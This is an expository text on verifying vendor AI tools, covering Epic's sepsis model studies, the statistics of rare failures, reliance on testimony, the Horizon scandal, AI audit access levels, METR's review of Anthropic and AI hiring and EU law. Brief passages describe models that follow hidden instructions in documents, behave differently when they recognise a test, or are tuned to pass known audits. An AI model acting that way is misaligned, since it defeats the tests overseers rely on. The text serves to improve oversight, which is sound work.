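Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot recognize sepsis while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest US vendor of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

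Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospitals in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared its scores for 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 with a definition of sepsis based on government criteria and diagnostic codes. The AUC was 0.63. They also calculated what would happen if every score of 6 or more, a threshold within Epic's recommended range, triggered an alert. The following table is based on the study's totals.

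| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model detects, here 843 of 2,552, or 33%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it raises no alert, here 29,775 of 35,903, or 83%. A doctor who receives an alert most wants to know how likely it is to be correct, which neither figure shows. Of the 6,971 patients the model flagged, 843 had sepsis, or 12%, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

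As with the fraud score, the share of correct alerts depends on the base rate, or how common the condition is. The base rate at Michigan was 6.6%. At a hospital with a base rate of 2% and the same sensitivity and specificity, the model would send about 7 correct alerts and 167 false ones for every 1,000 patients, so only 4% of the alerts would be correct.

A correct alert helps little if the doctor has already noticed the problem. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts.

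#### Why the figures differed

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the discrepancy in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and hospitals differ in how they bill. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise and when. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients.

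Later research at Michigan supported this explanation. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the model identified high-risk patients correctly 87% of the time when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone ordered a blood culture.

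Epic disputed the 2021 study. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a statement in which the company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and had left out the tuning a hospital should do first. Epic also said the model would probably have found 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. Hospitals do need to choose their own thresholds, and a higher one would have reduced the false alarms, but it could not have raised the model's sensitivity of 33%, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. Michigan Medicine's hospitals had also adopted the threshold used in the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

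Epic also denied that the model was secret, since administrators at its customers could see the full formula and the inputs. A careful reader might have noticed antibiotics among the inputs and suspected that the model's predictions relied on what doctors had already decided. But people needed records of what happened to patients, not just the formula, to learn that the model missed two-thirds of the cases at Michigan. This counts against the sceptic's premise that people must know how a system works to tell when it is wrong.

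Tests at more hospitals support Michigan's result. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined results from 11 sites and got an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. In one study of nine hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. But for a different product, which predicts that a patient will deteriorate, Epic's figure was 0.80 and the average in outside tests was 0.79. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a vendor's figure is inflated, or correct it by subtracting a fixed amount.

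### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for it, and this time its figures were about right. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 in a test on 227,091 visits at four health systems. The second version beat the first at every site.

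The researchers also worked out which threshold each site would need in order to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Base rate | Threshold | Specificity | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

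If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught far fewer cases than it expected. The table also shows that the share of correct alerts depends on more than the base rate. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet a larger share of MetroHealth's alerts were correct, because the model flagged 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth and 17% at Michigan.

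These results leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the score that early. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the hospital gets no useful warning about them, the model catches 42% of all sepsis cases there rather than 60%.

The answer also depends on what the tester counts. Tuttle and colleagues first counted each hospital stay once, using its highest score, and found that 14.5% of flagged stays involved sepsis. When they checked the scores hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only about 4% of the positive predictions were correct. The second figure is closer to what a nurse receiving the alerts would experience. Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for some hours, as Wong and colleagues recommend in their 2026 study. But in Tuttle's data, silencing lowered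 the AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm could silence a later correct one. A hospital should therefore test the alerts as its staff will receive them, with any silencing applied.

More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### Failures too rare to see

The sepsis model makes so many mistakes that a few thousand cases are enough to measure them. Other failures are much rarer, such as a software fault that attaches one household's score to another household's file. Suppose the county checks n files and finds no mix-ups. If mix-ups happen at a rate p, the probability of n clean files in a row is

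(1 − p)ⁿ

The county can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this probability less than 5%. Setting it equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the highest rate the county cannot rule out is about

p = 3/n

After 300 clean files, the county can rule out rates above 1%, but with 2,000 high scores a year, a rate just under 1% would still affect nearly 20 households. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean files, or three-quarters of the households the county serves. If one of the 300 files contains a mix-up, the county can rule out only rates above about 1.6%.

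The county needs to check small groups separately. If 5% of files are mainly in Spanish, a random sample of 300 files will include about 15 of them, and finding no errors in those 15 cannot rule out an error rate of 18% for Spanish files. The county would need about 6,000 random files to get 300 in Spanish. If its records show each file's language, it can avoid most of that work by selecting 300 Spanish files directly.

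The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble future cases. Three hundred letters that one landlord wrote from the same template provide little more evidence than one letter.

### Which hospitals test

In 2023, 61% of US hospitals using predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to a University of Minnesota summary of a *Health Affairs* study (Nong and colleagues, 2025). *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a later survey, in which 71% had used their own data to evaluate all or most of their models for accuracy. The rates were much lower for some kinds of hospital.

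| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Tested all or most models for accuracy | For bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Members of a hospital group | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |

The survey covers both models that hospitals built and models they bought. Nong's team found that hospitals that develop their own models are more likely to test, so the testing rate for bought models is probably lower than 71%. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that hospitals with higher profit margins reported testing more often.

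About half of the hospitals did not respond to the survey, and one person answered for each that did. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy. A hospital could answer "yes" after a five-month silent trial or after an afternoon of checks in a spreadsheet, and the survey had no question about whether any hospital had changed or rejected a model as a result. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in clinical use, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor and retire models.

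### What the tests miss

A test is only as reliable as the record of outcomes. The four-site study counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If nobody recognised the sepsis, the patient counted as healthy, so a model would be scored as correct if it missed the case and as raising a false alarm if it caught it. The county has the same problem with the files it never opens, though it can open some at random. A hospital can ask doctors to reread a sample of records, but the records may not contain enough information to tell who had sepsis.

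Once staff see a tool's output, their response can also change the outcomes used to test it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the patient then meets the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. A silent run, in which staff don't see the alerts, avoids this problem. Wong and colleagues considered this effect in their 2026 study and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new version arrived, so a large effect is unlikely there.

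Experts may disagree about what to count. Dutta and colleagues tested one model's scores against three official definitions of sepsis. They found that 5,832 patients had sepsis under one definition but only 2,366 did under another. The model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, and the definition under which it performed best depended on the measure used. A hospital that picks its definition after seeing such results can make the model look better than it is.

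Accurate scores do not guarantee better care, and a silent run cannot show whether staff would act on the alerts. Dutta and colleagues cite one hospital study in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after staff began receiving alerts based on Epic's model. That study compared patients before and after the change and used billing codes, so closer attention to sepsis, or more diagnoses of mild cases, could explain much of the fall. To isolate the effect of the alerts, a hospital would have to give them to some wards or patients and withhold them from others.

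#### Hidden behaviour

Ordinary cases seldom reveal behaviour that depends on an unusual trigger. If the county's language model follows invisible instructions in a landlord's letter, testing it on a thousand letters without such instructions will not reveal the problem. The county can plant instructions in test files, but it can only plant the kinds it has thought of. If a model can recognise a test, a silent run has an advantage over a benchmark because it uses real files, which need not differ from ordinary work. But a silent run cannot rule out behaviour triggered by something that has not yet happened, which is one argument for giving some outsiders deeper access.

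#### Text with no single right answer

The methods described so far suit systems that produce a score, but hospitals increasingly use systems that write text. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 73% of hospitals in a 2025 survey used AI to draft notes from recordings of doctors' conversations with patients. Two good notes on the same visit may have almost no sentences in common, so a tester cannot simply compare the output with a stored answer.

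The tester can turn part of the task into questions with right or wrong answers, such as whether the note included every drug the patient mentioned or added a symptom that nobody reported. Someone who listens to the recording can mark the note on each question, and the arithmetic of rare failures then applies. If 300 notes contained no invented drugs, for example, a hospital could rule out invented drugs in more than 1% of notes. Marking takes far longer than comparing scores, and it leaves out qualities such as whether the note gives the next doctor the right impression of how ill the patient is.

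For judgements like that one, the hospital has to ask several people and see how far they agree. Where pathologists often disagree about a diagnosis, *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends using a consensus of experts, further laboratory tests or later outcomes. The county would have the same problem with the language model's ratings of how consistent a household's account is. If two experienced caseworkers agree on only 80 of 100 accounts, a model that agrees with one of them on 80 may be as good as the other caseworker, or it may be wrong about different families. The county would have to read the 20 disagreements to find out.

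### Small buyers and shared tests

The county could manage a modest test. Checking 100 high-scoring files would show the share of correct scores to within about ten percentage points, enough to tell a score that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 19% of the time. If each file took a day, six investigators would need between three and four weeks, and they would open many of those files anyway.

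A small hospital's greater difficulty is having too few cases. The two critical access hospitals in Dutta's study together had 102 cases of sepsis in five and a half months. Estimating sensitivity to within ten percentage points takes about 90 cases, which each hospital would need most of a year to collect. A group that made up 5% of a hospital's sepsis patients would provide five or six cases a year, too few to reveal anything short of a severe failure. Small hospitals also need someone who can extract and analyse the data. Nong points out that hospitals with fewer resources tend to buy their models "off the shelf", and these may not suit local patients.

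Pooling would help with both problems. In the four-site study, each health system ran the same analysis on its own records and shared only the results, so no patient's data had to leave the system. Counties could do this through a body such as the GovAI Coalition, with one statistician writing the test for all. If 20 counties each checked 300 files on the same version of a score and found no mix-ups, together they could rule out an average rate above one in 2,000, while a single county could rule out only a rate above one in 100. Small hospitals that each have too few patients from a minority group to study alone could also combine their cases.

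Some results would not carry over from one buyer to another. Thresholds in the four-site study ran from 14 to 37, so each buyer would still have to set its own threshold and measure its own share of correct alerts. Shared tests are more useful for faults in the product itself, such as confusing two files or following instructions in hidden text. They also make it easier to notice when one buyer's results differ from the others', which might be the first sign of a badly mapped data field.

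Someone has to pay for this testing and keep the test cases away from vendors. Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, reports that the US health sector has asked the federal government for help evaluating AI tools. The need will grow after 28 December, when the duty to supply the 31 source attributes ends. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* quotes the head of a project on silent trials, who would like them to be a mandatory part of adopting medical AI. Without shared staff or funding, such a rule would burden independent hospitals most, because fewer than half of them now test most of their models.

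## When relying on a vendor or an auditor is justified

A small hospital that cannot test a sepsis alert has to take somebody's word that it works. Large buyers do the same for anything they lack the time or means to check. Philosophers call this relying on testimony. Vendor due diligence consists mostly of collecting testimony, so its value depends on whether the testimony gives the buyer good reason to believe it.

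John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that relying on experts is often justified. His example is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment. If people could know only what they had checked themselves, nobody would know the paper's result. Hardwig concluded that a person can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, as long as they have good reason to believe that someone else does. A layperson who insists on working everything out alone may be less rational than one who defers to an expert.

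If Hardwig is right, a county can know things about its fraud score even when only the vendor's engineers have seen the evidence. But the county needs good reason to believe that the vendor has that evidence and is reporting it honestly. For example, a vendor that never tested its score on self-employed people has no evidence of how well it works for them.

### Choosing whom to believe

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how novices can choose between experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. He suggested looking at the experts' arguments, credentials, track records and interests, and at whether other experts agree with them.

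A novice can check a track record even in a difficult subject. Someone who knows no astronomy can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. Before signing, the county could ask the vendor to predict what share of high-scoring files investigators will confirm, then compare the prediction with the results six months later. A company's general reputation is a weaker guide. For example, Epic's figures were too high for its first sepsis model but about right for the second.

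The vendor wants the sale, which is a reason to discount its praise of the product but not its admissions of weakness.

Agreement is easy to overrate when one source only repeats another. Suppose a consultant tells the county that the vendor's score is accurate, but has read only the vendor's brochure. The consultant would have said the same about a bad product with the same brochure, so the county has learned nothing new. Goldman makes this point about followers who repeat whatever their guru says, and it applies equally to three counties that bought a score because a fourth had. Their agreement would be much stronger evidence if each had tested the score on its own files.

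### What a good report is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a report should change the county's mind. Let p be the county's initial confidence that a product is good, g the share of good products that get a favourable report, and b the share of bad products that get one. After a favourable report, the county's confidence should be

gp / (gp + b(1 − p))

Suppose the county starts at even odds, so p is 50%. The figures for g and b below are invented.

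| Source | Good products that pass (g) | Bad products that pass (b) | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own report | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Independent audit | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |

A glowing report from the vendor barely changes the county's confidence in a product, because most bad products get one too. It is much more informative when a vendor doesn't write one. Passing an audit is stronger evidence than a glowing report because most bad products fail the audit, even though slightly fewer good products pass it than get a glowing report.

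If the two sources are independent, a pass from both raises confidence to about 86%. But an auditor who only reads the vendor's documents might pass 60% of bad products. The audit alone would then raise confidence to 60%, hardly more than the vendor's report does.

The confidence the county needs depends on the stakes. If buying a bad score does L units of harm and buying a good one brings G units of benefit, the purchase is worthwhile on average when confidence exceeds L/(L + G). If the harm is four times the benefit, the threshold is 80%, and the audit is enough. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%, and the audit and the vendor's report together are not enough. Adding a local test that distinguishes good scores from bad ones as well as the audit does would raise confidence to about 96%.

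Someone can also be confident in a product without knowing when it is wrong. The head of the fraud unit could be 96% sure that the score is good and still not know which families it misjudges. Testimony helps with this only if it is specific, such as an auditor's finding that the score is unreliable for people with irregular wages.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The UK Post Office relied for years on assurances about software it had not built, with disastrous results. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon recorded transactions and calculated how much cash each branch should hold. When the cash fell short, the Post Office usually demanded the difference from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person running the branch. Between 1999 and 2015, it used evidence from Horizon to prosecute about 700 people.

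Fujitsu told the Post Office that Horizon was working properly, and Fujitsu staff testified to this in court. The Post Office repeated this to subpostmasters and the public. It also said for years that nobody could alter a branch's accounts remotely, although Fujitsu staff could.

The Post Office had several ways to check. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors and could supply detailed transaction records for a disputed branch, but the Post Office often prosecuted without obtaining those records. It could also have counted the complaints. Hundreds of subpostmasters in different towns reported shortfalls they could not explain, which is the kind of independent agreement that Goldman says should carry weight. Many later said the Post Office's helpline staff had told them nobody else was having problems.

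An internal report in August 2010 explained why the Post Office had decided against an independent review. Among the reasons were that the Post Office would have to disclose the review in court and that any sign it doubted its own system could halt its prosecutions. That autumn, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had affected dozens of branches, and the notes of their discussion include a warning that the bug might affect court cases. The Post Office eventually hired a firm of investigators, Second Sight, which reported in 2013 that two bugs had affected 76 branches. The same month, a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of.

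The High Court ruled in 2019 that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon software had caused false shortfalls. The first volume of the public inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, found that some senior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. Yet the organisation had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

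The Post Office may have had reasonable grounds to trust an experienced supplier at first, but those grounds disappeared once complaints accumulated and its own staff learned of bugs. A buyer that relies on someone else's word therefore has to keep looking for reasons to stop, and the Post Office had a strong motive not to look. Its record of convictions was not reliable evidence that the software worked, because some innocent people had pleaded guilty to lesser charges in the hope of avoiding prison.

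Unlike a learned model, Horizon followed rules that people wrote, and each branch had a correct balance. An engineer could in principle reproduce a false shortfall, find the faulty code and repair it. A learned model's fraud score can be wrong about an honest family even when all the code works as intended. There may then be no bug to find and no error log entry, and the vendor could truthfully say that the system was working as designed.

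The county also uses its score differently, to decide whom to investigate, whereas prosecutors treated Horizon's figures as evidence that money was missing. An honest family has a chance to clear its name before anyone accuses it, as long as investigators don't treat the score as evidence of fraud.

### Inspection on the buyer's behalf

A buyer that cannot inspect a system might rely on an auditor who can, but how far the buyer can trust the auditor's findings depends on what the vendor lets the auditor see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares black-box access with two deeper kinds. White-box access adds the weights and activations and lets the auditor train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers the documents, data and internal test results from the model's development.

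Their main objection to black-box audits is that a model has far too many possible inputs to test. A 500-word letter, for example, has about 25 million variants that differ by one word, if each word could be any of 50,000. An auditor with the weights can search more efficiently. For the simple fraud score s = σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), the rate at which s changes with a fact xᵢ is

wᵢ × s(1 − s)

so the largest weight identifies the most influential fact. Similar calculations in a neural network can direct an auditor towards inputs that make it fail, although this is harder with text than with images.

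Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. An auditor with black-box access can only try example prompts, but one with access to the model's activations can test whether they contain information about the user's politics. If a classifier cannot recover that information, this is stronger evidence that the model does not act on it than any number of answers that show no pandering. A better classifier might still find it, though.

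White-box access also lets an auditor retrain a model slightly to see whether a dangerous ability that the developer tried to remove comes back. Development records can suggest what to test for, such as biases that an unrepresentative group of workers may have passed on when they graded the model's answers. A developer that knows what the black-box tests contain can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

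*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. Running the system shows how it would behave, and the same method works on any model. The two papers are compatible, since a minimum can be necessary without being sufficient. For the county's score, a black-box audit on well-chosen files might reveal most of what matters. It is much less adequate for a general model that can act on its own, because one rare failure could be severe.

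#### Keeping the vendor's secrets

Vendors object that deeper access could leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce this risk:

- The auditor sends tests to the developer's servers, which run them on the model's internals without letting anyone copy the weights. The auditor can first develop the tests on a mock version of the model.
- The auditor works in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries for on-site work.
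- Contracts and laws penalise leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

They add that a developer's own employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to hire those employees. They also concede that building remote access that is both flexible and secure is still an open research problem.

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposed letting trusted bodies inspect algorithms in full and keep what they see confidential, which Söderlund calls "qualified transparency". Such a body needs technical and legal expertise, impartiality and the power to act on what it finds. The EU's AI Act sets up oversight bodies of this kind, but Söderlund warns that their effect may be limited because the Act relies mainly on companies to assess their own high-risk systems. The authorities also have a great deal to oversee, and a model may remain too complex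 to understand even after a company has disclosed everything about it. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI go less far than the EU's. According to Kwon and Casper, they require developers to submit summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but provide no independent way to verify those summaries.

### Levels of assurance

"Independently audited" can mean three weeks of testing through an API or years of work inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels to make the difference clear.

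| Level | Typical length | What auditors see | What they might conclude | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, and a little internal information | Three weeks of tests found no evidence of a dangerous ability | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, past incidents, interviews with staff | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own rules for release | $1 million or more |
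| 3. High | Several years | Every model, the training data and any relevant decision | The company has hidden no large training run | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Records protected against tampering, and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. At the second, they repeat some of its tests, which can expose carelessness or selective reporting, but they still assume the company is not deliberately deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

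They also want each audit to list the conditions under which it holds, such as the model version and its safeguards, and to lapse when those conditions change. Otherwise its conclusions could become misleading within days. The county would have this problem if it relied on an audit of a language model that its vendor had since replaced.

Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from more auditing. The paper presents its cost figures as loose estimates. Its access levels are still useful for checking an auditor's claims, because a buyer can ask what kind of access a reassuring report was based on.

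The proposal is about companies that build the most advanced models. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a method better suited to ordinary purchases. Outside assessors interview everyone with a role in a system, from managers to the people it affects, and grade each stage of its development against a list of good practices. They also assess its results and recommend improvements. The researchers tried this on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and report that it uncovered problems specific to each system. But they ran these trials themselves and interviewed only six outside experts, so nobody yet knows how well the method works when others use it.

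### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic, a leading developer, in the second half of 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks assessing whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about 15 interviews and a review of internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

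METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its estimate from an index of test scores was 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR also said that it could be overstating the change because messier tasks might not show the same acceleration.

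Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot check most of its reasoning. The report states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

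The public therefore still relies on testimony, but from a source with different interests. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free use of the company's models. It has also published unwelcome conclusions. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. An evaluator willing to say this approves fewer bad reports, so its approval is better evidence that a report is sound.

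METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what the company knew. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report and kept a fuller version private. METR read both and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as Chan and Huamani report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nobody could have compared the two reports with only black-box access or the public version.

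Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. It describes METR's access as "employee-like" and names other organisations working with the company. If several of these evaluators separately examined the same evidence and agreed, outsiders would have much better grounds for confidence than if only one had examined it. For now, Anthropic chooses which evaluators get access and what they may publish.

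### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/40, or 0.75. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no pass mark. The ratio also does not show whether the tool selects people who would do the job well.

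The larger problem has been finding any audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, 267 of these employers were hiring in the city at the time, and they had published 14 audits and 12 notices. The students spent at most half an hour on each employer, so they may have missed some documents, but applicants are unlikely to search longer.

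The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only when a tool plays a predominant role in the decision. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, notes that employers can stay outside the law by giving that role to human managers. Employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool's role is predominant. The researchers call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, uses no such tool or considers itself exempt. An employer could therefore use a nominal human reviewer to avoid an audit that would have shown whether the tool needed closer scrutiny.

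Most of the published audits showed no ratio below the usual warning level. But an employer with a poor result has an incentive to stop using the tool or decide that the law does not apply, so the published audits probably look better than the unpublished ones.

An audit requirement needs someone to check whether the audits exist, and New York City did little checking for at least the first two years of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144. The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one. The city has since promised improvements, according to the title of DCI Consulting's *NY State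 Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

### Who pays the auditor

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can hire a different one after a bad report. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can turn auditing into rubber-stamping, as they say happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. Making the fee independent of the result is not enough, because the auditor may still hope for more work. Even an unpaid evaluator may hesitate to criticise a developer that can refuse access to the next model.

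How auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect whether their reports are accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for a random half of the factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot show how much was due to payment alone. Many AI risks, unlike pollution, have no agreed unit of measurement, but AI auditors have much the same incentives.

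Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators or business customers could pay for audits instead, or the whole industry could pay through a levy. They do not choose among these options because there is little evidence on how well they work. Insurers are a promising choice where they cover the losses, since an inaccurate audit would cost them money.

Customers could also split the cost of an audit. If 100 counties shared a $300,000 audit of a widely used fraud score, each would pay $3,000. Their contracts would have to require the vendor to give the auditor access, and the auditor would need to know which version each county used. Counties would want the truth before buying the score, but a county that had already used it to investigate hundreds of families might prefer not to learn that it was faulty, much as the Post Office avoided a review of Horizon. The auditor should therefore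 be free to publish the results without permission from the vendor or the counties.

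## Whether the law accepts vendor due diligence as oversight

A county that has questioned its vendor, read the answers and paid its share of an audit may still not have met its legal duties, which depend on where the county is and how it uses the score. The EU regulates high-risk AI as a product and has separate rules for decisions about individuals. The United States has no equivalent general law, so industry regulators, professional bodies and the courts determine whether due diligence is enough.

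### How the AI Act divides the work

Under Article 14(3) of the EU's AI Act, the vendor of a high-risk system must, before the sale, work out what oversight the system needs, build in the measures it can, and identify others for the buyer to carry out. Article 13 lists what the vendor's instructions for use must contain, and Article 26 sets out the buyer's duties.

| | Vendor | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
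| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it, and describes the measures needed | Assigns people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Information | Writes complete, correct and clear instructions | Uses the system according to the instructions |
| Data | Describes the input data the system needs, when appropriate | Ensures that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
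| After launch | Explains the maintenance the system needs, including software updates | Monitors the system, reports serious incidents, and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |

If vendors complied fully with Article 13, buyers would know far more than most do now. The instructions must state the accuracy the vendor measured, the metrics it used and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. None of the 39 sheets that vendors wrote for the GovAI Coalition fully described such tests. But Article 13 requires vendors to report performance for particular groups, or describe their training data, only "when appropriate", which they may interpret narrowly.

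Article 26 does not require the buyer to check any of this before using the system. A European town that uses a fraud score would have to monitor it "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions never mention self-employed people, the town could arguably comply without counting the score's errors about them. But a buyer with reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff use it as instructed, must tell the vendor and the authorities and stop using it. This gives the town an incentive not to compare its results by group, because without that comparison it may never have a reason to stop.

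*Regulating AI Agents* criticises the Act for placing "only minimal obligations" on deployers to carry out the oversight measures that vendors specify. On its reading, a deployer's only explicit oversight duty is to appoint competent people. The Act can also be read more strictly, because deployers must follow the vendor's instructions, and those instructions must include the oversight measures. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing" those measures, which would be strange wording if they could ignore them. But even on the stricter reading, the oversight required of a deployer is only as good as the vendor's instructions. For example, if the instructions call only for a trained person to review high scores, the town can comply by training someone.

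Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the vendor has to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, even though the bias also has causes in the workplace, such as people's motivation and how an organisation runs. A vendor that puts a warning on the screen still cannot give the head of a fraud unit more than thirty seconds for each file. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because showing that a reviewer relied too much on a system often requires knowing the right answer.

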